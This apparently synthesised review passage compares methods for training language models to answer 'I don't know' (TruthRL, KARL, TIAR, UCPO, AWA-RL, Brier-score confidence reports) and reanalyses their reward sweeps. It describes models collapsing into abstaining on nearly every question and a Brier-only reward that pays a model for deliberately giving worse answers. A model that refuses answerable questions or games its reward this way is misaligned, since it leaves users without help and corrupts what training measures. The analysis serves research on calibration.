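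TruthRL came close to blanket abstention once. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model got 3.6% of the questions wrong and almost none right, so it must have abstained on about 96%. The reward values had not changed. Rule-based graders often reject correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so the switch could have pushed the accuracy measured in training well below 50%. The paper does not report how often the rule-based grader accepted answers before training, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

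The results without documents are harder to explain with the theory. Under the binary reward, Llama's accuracy on CRAG without documents was 42.8% and Qwen's was 35.3%, both below 50%. If the models were also trained without documents, the accuracy condition probably held throughout, yet after training with the ternary reward they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions, respectively. They were also selective about which questions they answered, since correct answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one.

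Wei and colleagues also searched for the best batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The main results would not include any run that collapsed during this search. TruthRL shows that a ternary reward can work with well-chosen settings, but not how often it fails with others.

### What the theory and experiments leave out

Che and colleagues trained only Qwen2.5 models, on questions with short factual answers. They deliberately used four hard questions for every easy one, with almost none of medium difficulty. With a more even spread of difficulty, a model might learn which questions to keep answering before the shared bias makes it abstain on all of them.

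The models' first token also determined whether they answered or abstained. A model that reasons first, as in TruthRL, can detect that its attempt is failing and then abstain, so it may have a better confidence signal. It can also express uncertainty in many ways, and no single token controls them all. Che and colleagues did not test such free-form refusals.

The 1/t rate assumes that each update is proportional to the gradient. Many developers instead use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With Adam, a small gradient can still produce a sizeable update, so a model could collapse or recover at a quite different speed.

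The theorems do not cover an ordinary language model either. Che and colleagues extend their proof from a simple gate to full text responses, but only when separate parameters control the content of answers and the content of refusals. An ordinary transformer uses the same parameters for both. The KL anchor then also pulls the wording of refusals back towards the starting model's, and this pull does not fade as the model abstains more. Because the parameters are shared, it could change how often the model answers, but the theory does not predict whether the model would answer more or less often.

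The full-model experiments use ordinary transformers, so they show that a collapse can happen outside the cases the theorems cover. But every refusal ended after one token, so the anchor had no further wording to act on. It is still an open question whether the anchor's pull on a longer refusal would help a collapsed model recover.

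## What happens when the reward values are changed

In a reward sweep, researchers train the same model several times and change only one reward value between runs. Three papers report sweeps of the ternary reward. As the reward for abstaining rose, coverage fell gradually in some sweeps, fell suddenly in others, and barely changed in a few.

The papers write their rewards in different ways, so the table converts them to the break-even confidence t*.

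| Source | Models | Questions | Values | Range of t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Granite-3.3-2B, Qwen-3-4B | Medical exams, maths | a from −0.95 to 0.3 | 2.5% to 65% |
| *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Short factual questions | a from −1 to 0.5 | 0% to 75% |
| *Honesty over Accuracy* | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-4B | Logic puzzles, maths, medical exams | λ from 0 to 20 | 0% to 95% |

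The three papers' ranges of t* overlap less than they seem to. *Honesty over Accuracy* has no runs between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so it tests no t* between 0% and 50%, where most of the values in the other two papers lie.

### Two models on medical exam questions

Jha and colleagues trained Granite and Qwen on MedMCQA, the medical exam questions described earlier, with four abstention rewards.

| Abstention reward a | t* | Granite abstained (%) | Granite risk | Qwen abstained (%) | Qwen risk |
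|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 51% | 0.0 | 39% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0 | 50% | 6.5 | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.0 | 29% | 16.0 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100.0 | None | 41.0 | 18% |

Raising a from −0.25 to 0 made Granite go from answering nearly every question to declining most of them, while Qwen changed much more gradually. Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate changes in the reward better. But the two models come from different developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

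The models' accuracy offers a simpler explanation. Without an "I don't know" option, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that cannot rank its own answers should switch from answering everything to answering nothing when t* passes its average accuracy. That point is a = −0.06 for Granite, inside the interval where its abstention rate jumped, and a = 0.35 for Qwen, above every value in the sweep. At the lowest value of a, t* equals the 25% chance of guessing correctly among four options, so abstaining gains nothing, and neither model abstained. This explanation is an inference from the published percentages, which Jha and colleagues do not test.

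Average accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because both models could, to some extent, rank their answers by how likely they were to be right. Qwen declined 41% of questions at a = 0.3, and its risk fell by more than half. Without the ability to rank its answers, it would have answered every question at all four values of a. At a = 0, Granite was right on 71% of the questions it still answered, well above its usual accuracy.

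Granite abstained on every question at a = 0.3, which looks slightly too cautious because that 71% accuracy is above the 65% threshold, t*. Per 100 questions, giving the same 21 answers would have earned 9 points, while declining them earned 6.3. But Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. With 21 answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 86%, so abstaining on every question may have been the best policy.

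Granite's rise from 7% to 78% is far too large to be sampling error with a test set of this size, but Qwen's rise from 6.5% to 16% is only just larger than chance would explain. These comparisons don't account for differences between training runs, and the paper gives only one result per reward value.

### The same model after a supervised warm-up

Jha and colleagues repeated the Granite sweep after the two kinds of supervised training described earlier. The table shows results for the model that began with R-Tuning. A dash means they did not try that value.

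| Abstention reward a | t* | Abstained on MedMCQA (%) | Abstained on MATH (%) | Risk on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | – | 5.4 | 73% |
| −0.9 | 5% | – | 6.6 | 74% |
| −0.8 | 10% | – | 7.6 | 65% |
| −0.6 | 20% | – | 26.0 | 66% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 4.0 | 44.4 | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.0 | 81.2 | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 7.0 | 96.1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 5.0 | 98.0 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | – | 98.2 | 61% |

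On MATH, abstention rose with each increase in the abstention reward a. It rose fastest between a = −0.6 and a = −0.25, where t* goes from 20% to 37.5%. The model got about a third of its answers right when it rarely abstained, so the fastest rise again came where t* passes average accuracy.

Adjusting a was not very useful, though. Raising it from −0.95 to 0 cut coverage from 95% to 4%, but reduced risk only from 73% to 51%. The model lost nearly all of its correct answers and was still wrong about half the time when it did answer.

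These figures probably come from more than 100 problems, because most are multiples of 0.2%, as a test set of 500 would produce. With 500 problems, the last two rows would contain only about ten answers each, too few to estimate risk reliably. The paper's percentages for a = −0.7 add up to 104%, so this sweep contains at least one error.

On MedMCQA, after the same warm-up, changing the abstention reward a had almost no effect, and the model abstained on 4% to 8% of the questions at all four values. At a = 0.1, it answered 95% of the questions and got 48% of those right, below the t* of 55%. Its average reward was −0.025, whereas always abstaining would have earned 0.1. Jha and colleagues blame R-Tuning's poor results on an excess of "I don't know" responses after the supervised step, but that is hard to reconcile with how rarely the model ended up abstaining.

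Random labels gave a third pattern. On MedMCQA, abstention rose with each increase in a across six values, from 3% at a = −0.5 to 73% at a = 0, but the accuracy of the remaining answers varied between 34% and 49% without a clear trend. The extra abstentions replaced right and wrong answers at similar rates, perhaps because the warm-up had taught the model to say "I don't know" regardless of the question.

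Results at neighbouring points in this sweep can also be noisy. The share of correct responses went from 39% to 31% and back to 39% as a increased from −0.5 to −0.4 and then to −0.25. Jha and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic, but the values in their table are not.

### A sudden drop on factual questions

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* reports a sweep over the reward value a in which the results appear to change abruptly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TruthRL's method at a = −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0, using GRPO with five responses per question. They trained a separate model for each value on each of three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA).

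At a = −1 (t* = 0%), the models answered almost everything. At a = −0.9 (t* = 5%), coverage dropped abruptly on all three sets. Raising a further, up to t* = 50%, changed coverage little and sometimes increased it.

The paper's main experiments extend the range to a = 0.5 and add two more models. The last column shows answer accuracy at a = 0.5, where t* is 75%.

| Model and questions | Coverage, a = −0.5 (%) | Coverage, a = 0 (%) | Coverage, a = 0.5 (%) | Accuracy of answers, a = 0.5 |
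|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 51.7 | 50.6 | 47.0 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 19.5 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 73.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 50.1 | 50.5 | 46.4 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 20.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 74.2 | 77.5 | 75.5 | 65% |
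| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 38.2 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 91.7 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 89% |

Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine rows. The exception is Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose by seven points as abstaining became more rewarding. In four rows, the models answered more questions at a = 0.5 than at a = −0.5, the opposite of what the rewards encourage.

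A policy that stays the same when the reward values change can still be the right one. If a model almost certainly knows the answer to some questions and almost certainly doesn't know the rest, the same policy is best over a wide range of rewards. That could easily be true of factual questions, because a model that has never learned a fact rarely guesses it correctly.

The last column makes this an unlikely explanation for the upper half of the range. In six of the nine rows, fewer than 75% of the answers were right, so answering earned less on average than abstaining. Those models would have scored higher by never answering, and higher still by giving only their most reliable answers, but training did not produce this lower coverage. However, these accuracies come from test questions, and the models may have been more accurate on their training questions, which each run went through eight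 times.

A weaker sign of the same problem appears at the lower end. On the questions that the a = 0 models declined, the original models had been right about 16% of the time, averaged over the nine rows. If the models at a = −0.9 declined similar questions, they should have answered them, because t* is only 5% at that reward value.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may cause the jump, because it gives an abstention among wrong answers the same advantage at any a above −1. The paper instead points to the fading gradients that Che and colleagues describe. It includes no sweep without the division and none with a different anchor, so its results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It also has only one run per value.

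### Penalties from 1 to 20

*Honesty over Accuracy* uses the largest penalties and calls training with an error penalty "Reinforced Hesitation". It uses Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation that could distort the penalties.

Its main experiment uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements who does which. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven inhabitants, without a KL anchor, and tested it on 10,000 more. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy.

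| Error penalty λ | t* | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | About 80% | 4–5% |
| 2 | 67% | 70–85% | About 3% |
| 5 | 83% | About 66% | About 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 60–67% | Below 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | None |

The rows for λ = 0 and λ = 5 follow from the average rewards these models earned when the researchers scored them with several different penalties. The other rows use approximate figures from the text.

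Up to λ = 10, the penalty gave a useful trade-off between coverage and risk. The models were also selective about which puzzles they declined. With λ = 1, the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

The λ = 10 run came close to collapse partway through training. Around step 80 of 312, the model was abstaining on about 90% of all puzzles and 97% of the easy ones. It then began answering more, and by step 300 it was abstaining on about 40% of all puzzles and about 10% of the easy ones. If training had stopped at step 80, the penalty would have appeared to cause near-total abstention.

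With λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle, which earns a reward of 0. The λ = 10 model earned 0.559 per puzzle when the researchers scored it with the same penalty of 20. A model of the same size trained on the same puzzles could therefore do far better than abstaining, but the λ = 20 run did not find such a policy. This contradicts the paper's claim that abstaining on every puzzle maximises reward under a severe penalty. It is the clearest case in the three papers of a model collapsing to a policy that did not maximise its reward.

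The puzzles had an extra penalty that probably contributed to the collapse. A response that ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens lost 1.5λ instead of λ. With λ = 20, that was 30 points, while "I don't know" lost nothing. About 40% of responses ran over the limit at the start of training, so answering everything must have lost a lot of reward in the early steps, as Che and colleagues' account of collapse requires. No run separates the effect of long responses from that of wrong ones. A longer run might also have recovered.

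For λ = 10 and above, one caption in the paper's appendix gives an error rate of 10–15%, while the main text gives a rate below 1%. The main text must be right about λ = 10, because getting 10% of the puzzles wrong would lower the model's average score by 2 points, and it could not then have averaged 0.559.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, and Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA. They tested on 2,538 maths problems and 4,183 medical questions, with 16 responses to each. The MedMCQA figure at λ = 10 instead comes from the model's most probable response.

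| Error penalty λ | t* | MATH coverage (%) | MATH risk | MedMCQA coverage (%) | MedMCQA risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9 | 11% | 100.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9 | 7% | 53.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 67% | 91.8 | 7% | 21.1 | 25% |
| 5 | 83% | 87.0 | 6% | 7.3 | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 65.6 | 4% | 0.4 | Not reported |

Coverage fell on both sets with every increase in the penalty. Raising λ from 0 to 5 reduced coverage by 13 points on MATH and 93 on MedMCQA. Without a penalty, the maths model was right 88% of the time and the medical model only 50%, so the same t* rules out many more medical answers.

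The researchers checked whether the models declined the right problems by looking at how often the λ = 0 model solved the problems each model usually declined. On MATH, it solved 34% of the problems declined at λ = 1 and 75% of those declined at λ = 10. Both figures are below the corresponding t*, so as a group these problems were not worth answering. The same was true in every other comparison.

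At λ = 10, the medical model abstained on almost everything, which may well have been correct. Even the cautious λ = 5 model was right on only 87% of its answers, below the 91% that answering requires at λ = 10. Accuracy might still have reached 91% on some smaller group of questions, but nothing in the results suggests a loss as large as in the λ = 20 puzzle run, where abstaining gave up more than half a point per puzzle.

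The MATH results are probably slightly too favorable. For each penalty, the researchers kept the checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that earned the highest reward on the same problems they used for the results. This selection would leave out the λ = 10 run's unstable period of high abstention. Small differences between penalties are also unreliable. When scored with a penalty of 2, the λ = 1 model did slightly better than the λ = 2 model, at 0.753 against 0.749.

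### Why the responses differ

In these sweeps, a model's average accuracy seems to determine roughly where its coverage falls, and its ability to rank its answers seems to determine how steeply it falls. If the model ranks its answers poorly, coverage falls abruptly because the model cannot drop its worst answers first.

Two results on MedMCQA show that average accuracy and t* are not enough to predict the outcome. Granite answered nothing at a = 0.3 (t* = 65%), while Qwen3-1.7B at λ = 2 (t* = 67%) answered 21% of the questions and got 75% of those right. Without abstention, their accuracies were similar, at 47% and 50%. Qwen3-1.7B may have been better at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be right, but the experiments also used different prompts, warm-ups and versions of GRPO. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* measured how well several confidence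 scores separated right from wrong answers in its starting models, but did not compare this with how coverage responded to the reward. None of the three papers varied ranking ability alone, as Che and colleagues did in their simulations.

Granite's MATH runs at a = −0.25 are better evidence that the starting rate of abstention matters, because they ended far apart with and without R-Tuning. But the supervised step may also have made the model worse at maths, which would itself favour abstaining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting rate.

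The effect of the estimator is harder to judge. The sudden drop at a = −0.9 occurred with GRPO, and the more orderly results for high penalties came from Dr. GRPO, as expected if dividing by the standard deviation causes the drop. But Jha and colleagues also used GRPO, and their R-Tuning model abstained on only 6.6% of MATH problems at a = −0.9, so GRPO alone is not enough to cause the drop.

Differences in question difficulty might explain why the two results differ. In the earlier example with a = −0.9, GRPO favoured abstaining when the model had a 20% chance of answering correctly. If the chance is 30%, the abstention's average advantage falls to about −0.28, and GRPO discourages abstaining. The R-Tuning model got roughly 30% of its MATH answers right. On factual questions, a model often has almost no chance of answering correctly, so more groups contain only abstentions and wrong answers,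 and those groups favour abstaining. This explanation fits both sweeps but remains a conjecture, and testing it would require training the same model on the same questions with and without the division.

The effect of the abstention reward a also depends on the question format. On a four-option test, guessing is right often enough that abstaining is worse whenever a is below −0.5, so differences between values of a near −1 should matter only on open-ended questions.

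Chance could also explain some of the contrast. None of the three papers reports repeated runs at the same reward value. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the batch size determined whether a model reached 100% abstention. Where behavior changes sharply with the reward, two runs at the same value could likewise end very differently, and with only one run per value, that variation would look like an effect of the reward.

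### Penalties stated only in the prompt

Telling a model about a penalty has much less effect than training with one. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by giving them an explicit scoring rule with penalties of up to 100. A penalty of 100 puts t* at 99%. No model abstained on any of the 1,273 clinical exam questions in MedQA at any penalty. The largest reported effect was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

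They also compared the two approaches on their own medical model. Before any training with a penalty, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered its abstention rate on MedMCQA from 6.6% to 5.9%. Models trained with penalties of 1 and 5 abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions, respectively. The training prompts also stated the penalty, but the first comparison suggests that the wording contributed little.

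In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the effect of the stated threshold separately from that of the rest of the prompt. He gave 12 versions of four open models 500 short factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a given value. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, though the models already abstained on 93% of the questions at the 50% threshold, which left little room for an increase. Without the line, they abstained on only 24% at the 50% threshold, and raising it to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

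More capable models may respond better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored below a model that never answers.

The extra line also matters for reward sweeps, because the prompt influences how often a model abstains at the start of training. Two sweeps with identical reward values could start from very different abstention rates if one prompt merely permits "I don't know" and the other lists it as one of two allowed replies. None of the three papers varied the training prompt while keeping the rewards fixed.

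## Alternatives to one fixed reward for abstaining

In the sweeps, a reward value that suited one model or set of questions often failed on another. Some researchers therefore vary the reward for abstaining, so that answering "I don't know" raises the model's reward on questions it gets wrong and lowers it on questions it gets right. Others train the model to answer every question, then apply a separate rule after training to choose which answers to withhold.

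An early example of a varying reward comes from image classification. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, gave a classifier one extra output for abstaining. If the classifier puts probability u on that output, its loss on an image is

(1 − u)H + k log(1/(1 − u))

where H is the ordinary classification loss over the real classes and k is the penalty for abstaining. With k = 0, the classifier can bring its loss to zero by abstaining on every image. With a very large k, it never abstains. To steer between the two, they first trained without abstention, then set k to a small value based on the loss so far and raised it step by step. Abstaining was therefore cheap at first and became more expensive as the classifier learned.

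### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every answer fails

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, sets the rewards for each question based on the eight responses the model has just sampled. If at least one is correct, a correct answer gets +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer −1. The abstention reward a is therefore −1 on some questions and +1 on others.

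If the model gets a question right once in eight tries, one group might contain a correct answer, an abstention and six wrong answers. With a fixed abstention reward of a = 0, the abstention would have an advantage of +0.90. Under KARL's rule, the one correct answer, even if it was lucky, lowers the abstention's advantage to −0.38, the same as that of each wrong answer. The correct answer gets +2.65.

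For the same question, a group with one abstention and seven answers has no correct answer 39% of the time, and the abstention then gets +2.65. Over all groups with this split, the abstention averages about +0.76, so the rule still favours abstaining. If the model instead gets a question wrong 75% of the time, the average is about −0.15, and the rule trains the model to answer it.

The rule therefore has its own break-even confidence, which the developer doesn't set directly. It depends on the size of the group and the number of abstentions in the group.

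| Group size | Abstentions in the group | Chance of success at which the average push is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 | 22% |
| 8 | 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 7 | 50% |
| 16 | 1 | 14% |

A larger group is more likely to include a lucky answer, which makes the rule favour answering. As the model abstains more, fewer answers are left that could be right, so the rule favours abstaining more. On a four-option test, a blind guess is right often enough that the rule encourages guessing when abstentions are rare. This problem hardly arises with the open-ended questions that Gao and colleagues used for training.

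Their own tests partly fit the calculation. With groups of four, the trained Llama model abstained on 56.8% of Natural Questions and got 32.2% right. With groups of eight, it abstained on 40.6% and got 42.7% right. Groups of 16 gave almost the same result as groups of eight.

KARL's rule alone does little about the abstention trap, because in a group of abstentions and wrong answers, normalisation produces the same advantages whether an abstention earns 0 or +1. Gao and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a binary reward, which gives abstentions and wrong answers the same score, so those groups no longer push the model towards abstaining. The other half use KARL's rule so that the model keeps producing some abstentions. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's rule.

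The table shows what each part contributed for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Training | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 25% |
| KARL's rule throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 28% |
| First-stage mixture throughout | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 38% |
| Both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 28% |

KARL's rule alone gave results close to those of the fixed ternary reward. Adding the first stage raised coverage from 50% to 59% at the same risk, so most of the benefit came from protecting the model's answers early in training.

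The benefit was less clear for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. KARL raised its correct answers to 26.3%, from 11.9% with the fixed ternary reward, but also raised its wrong answers from 5.1% to 24.2%. If abstaining scores a = 0, the KARL model averages 0.02, below the ternary model's 0.07. For Llama, the KARL model averages 0.26 and the ternary model 0.23.

Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score that puts KARL ahead for both models. It multiplies coverage by the share of questions not answered wrongly, then adds the abstention rate multiplied by the share answered correctly. A model that always guesses scores its accuracy, so even at 1% accuracy it beats a model that always abstains, which scores zero. Whether KARL improved Qwen depends on how much a user minds errors, and setting a fixed reward scale requires the same judgement.

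The method also needs a suitable mixture of data. As the earlier results showed, a purely binary first stage permanently removed abstention, and a very easy training set left almost none. KARL still performed about as well as usual when the training questions were so hard that the original Llama model got only about 10% of them right.

### TIAR: adjusting the advantage after normalisation

KARL asks only whether any answer was right, whereas TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses the share that were right. It keeps the rewards of +1, 0 and −1 and computes the usual group-normalised advantages. It then takes p̂, the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers, and adds

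s(1 − 2p̂)

to the advantage of every abstention. The strength s is 1 in the main experiments. Because the adjustment comes after normalisation, the advantages of correct and wrong answers stay as they were, which avoids the coupling problem.

In the group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, p̂ is 1/7, and the abstention's advantage rises from +0.90 to +1.61. In a group with five correct answers, two abstentions and one wrong answer, each abstention's advantage falls from −0.71 to −1.37.

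TIAR's adjustment never changes the sign of an abstention's advantage, because the added term, like the original advantage, is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The threshold stays at 50% accuracy, and TIAR only strengthens the incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it. In the groups behind the abstention trap, p̂ is 0, so the advantage of a lone abstention among seven wrong answers rises from +2.65 to +3.65, which in theory makes the trap worse.

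Pan and colleagues did not report a collapse, but they trained for only 20 steps, on 656 questions. They tested on AbstentionBench, which has 20 datasets in 31 subsets and includes questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Their main measure was abstention F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

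TIAR had a higher F1 than the fixed ternary reward on 17 of the 31 subsets, and higher accuracy on 11 of the 24 with reference answers. If the two methods were equally good and the subsets independent, TIAR would still have the higher F1 on at least 17 subsets about 36% of the time. The claim that TIAR leads in five of six categories is based on one dataset per category, and it counts a tie or a win on only one of two models as a lead.

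The results for different strengths also look noisy. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Llama's accuracy was 54% at s = 0, 37% at s = 0.3, 56% at s = 0.5 and 55% at s = 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment destabilises training, but with one run at each strength, an unlucky run at 0.3 would produce the same pattern. They also report averages inconsistently. In the text they call TIAR's average F1 of 71.9 the highest, but in one table they list 72.45 for the fixed ternary reward.

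### UCPO: giving abstentions a separate channel

UCPO, from Zeng and colleagues, goes further and takes abstentions out of the normalisation. It compares correct and wrong answers only with each other, and calculates the advantage of an abstention from the advantage of the correct answers. In outline,

A(abstention) = g × A(correct)

where g is a scaling factor that UCPO recalculates during training. A large number of correct answers can then no longer push an abstention's advantage below zero merely by raising the group's average.

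UCPO also discards every group that lacks either a correct or a wrong answer. This removes the groups containing only abstentions and wrong answers, which cause the abstention trap. But it also removes every group for a question the model never gets right, so the model can learn to abstain on such a question only by generalizing from other questions.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, which reported the sharp drop at a = −0.9, also replicates UCPO on factual questions. The table compares the replication with TruthRL at a = 0.

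| Model and questions | UCPO coverage (%) | UCPO risk | TruthRL coverage (%) | TruthRL risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 14.7 | 27% | 50.6 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 36.7 | 61% | 19.7 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 56.0 | 14% | 72.7 | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.4 | 35% | 50.5 | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 41.2 | 72% | 20.1 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 46.0 | 11% | 78.1 | 15% |
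| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 60.7 | 33% | 77.5 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 25.9 | 28% | 43.4 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 74.2 | 7% | 90.1 | 11% |

UCPO's coverage ranged from 14.7% to 74.2% and did not follow the difficulty of the questions. Both Qwen models answered far more of PopQA than of Natural Questions, although they got most of their PopQA answers wrong. The discarded groups may explain this. PopQA asks about many obscure facts, so it probably has the most questions that a model never gets right, and UCPO does not train directly on those. However, Llama did not show this pattern.

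The replication kept UCPO's original settings, which may not suit these questions. It also used five responses per question, so many groups would have had no correct answer or no wrong answer by chance. Each result comes from a single run, as with the other methods in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*.

### AWA-RL: using the model's earlier ability

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes AWA-RL, a method for training search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. AWA-RL ties the reward for each question to the model's prior ability on that question, and a "courage" factor, γ, controls how that ability translates into the reward. This is meant to discourage abstaining on questions the model could already handle and encourage it on the rest.

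The best results came at γ = 0.2, with a model that had already gone through supervised training. Precision rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Precision is presumably the share of given answers that were right. If so, the share of questions answered fell from about 99% to 80%, and wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 27%.

The refusal rate settled within 20 to 30 steps, at a level that depended on γ. This makes γ more useful as a control than the abstention reward in the factual-question sweep, where changing the reward barely affected coverage. But a developer still has to train a separate model for each value of γ. Prior ability may also become a poor guide as training continues, because a reward based on the model's earlier record still favours abstaining on questions it has since learned to answer.

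### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the model must answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. At deployment, the system shows the answer only if c is above the break-even confidence t*, and otherwise shows "I don't know". The model therefore no longer learns to choose "I don't know" as a response.

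The training reward has two parts. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

wY + 1 − (Y − c)²

where w is the weight on correctness. The rest is a Brier score, which falls with the squared distance between the reported confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% gives an average Brier score of 0.79, while reporting 90% gives 0.43. The best report is always the true chance p.

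The push on the report is 2(p − c), which is large whenever the report is far from p. It does not include the slope h(1 − h) that weakened both the reward and the KL anchor. If a model reports zero confidence on a question it gets right 95% of the time, the push on its report is 1.9. If an answer gate were open only 0.1% of the time on the same question, with λ = 4.5, the push on the gate's log-odds would be about 0.0007. The two numbers measure changes in different quantities, but only the second shrinks towards zero as the model approaches the degenerate policy.

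This argument assumes that the reported confidence is a continuous number. If the model instead writes its confidence as text, it has to sample the tokens, and training barely changes the probability of a value that the model almost never samples. Che and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble because language models usually start out overconfident.

They simulated the repair with the same penalty and confidence signals that had made the answer gate collapse to zero coverage. With reports, coverage was 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2% for the weak, medium and strong signals, compared with best possible values of 3.5%, 25.9% and 46.9%.

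They also tried keeping abstention as an action and replacing the KL anchor with a penalty on changes to the model's parameters. This nearly restored the best coverage for the medium and strong signals, but coverage stayed at zero for the weak one. Developers do not normally make this replacement, and the report needed no special anchor.

The threshold should not be used during training. When Che and colleagues removed the Brier signal for reports below t*, those reports again produced no gradient, so the model could not learn to correct them. The learned confidence drifted to the threshold, and the results were no better and sometimes worse.

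### Why the Brier score needs a correctness reward

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can gain by making its answers worse. Suppose its best answer to a hard question has a 30% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and reports 30%, it averages 0.79. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and honestly reports 0%, it scores 1, because the outcome is easier to predict.

Adding the correctness reward changes the order.

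| Weight on correctness w | Best answer, report 30% | Certainly wrong answer, report 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

More generally, if the report equals the true chance p, a small increase in p changes the average reward at a rate of

w − 1 + 2p

With w = 0, the rate is negative whenever p is below 50%. Always guessing loses reward on these questions at λ = 1, so the perverse incentive appears where abstention matters most. Any weight above 1 makes the rate positive for every p. With w = 1, the rate is zero at p = 0, so a model that is certain to be wrong and reports this gains nothing from the first small improvement.

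RLCR, a method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), is at this boundary, w = 1, because it gives correctness and the Brier score equal weight. The model writes its confidence as part of its response. Che and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward is both accurate and calibrated. The warning about w = 1 concerns how training reaches that policy, which the proof does not cover.

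The difference between w = 1 and w = 2 may matter little at p = 0, because a model that never samples a correct answer cannot learn from one under either weight. It matters more when correct answers are rare but do occur. At p = 5%, the reward rises with accuracy at a rate of 0.1 with w = 1 and 1.1 with w = 2. Che and colleagues did not train a language model with both weights, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

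### Results with two language models

Che and colleagues used w = 2 to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on the question mixture that had made it stop answering. On the high-accuracy questions, coverage at the 81.8% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% in three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

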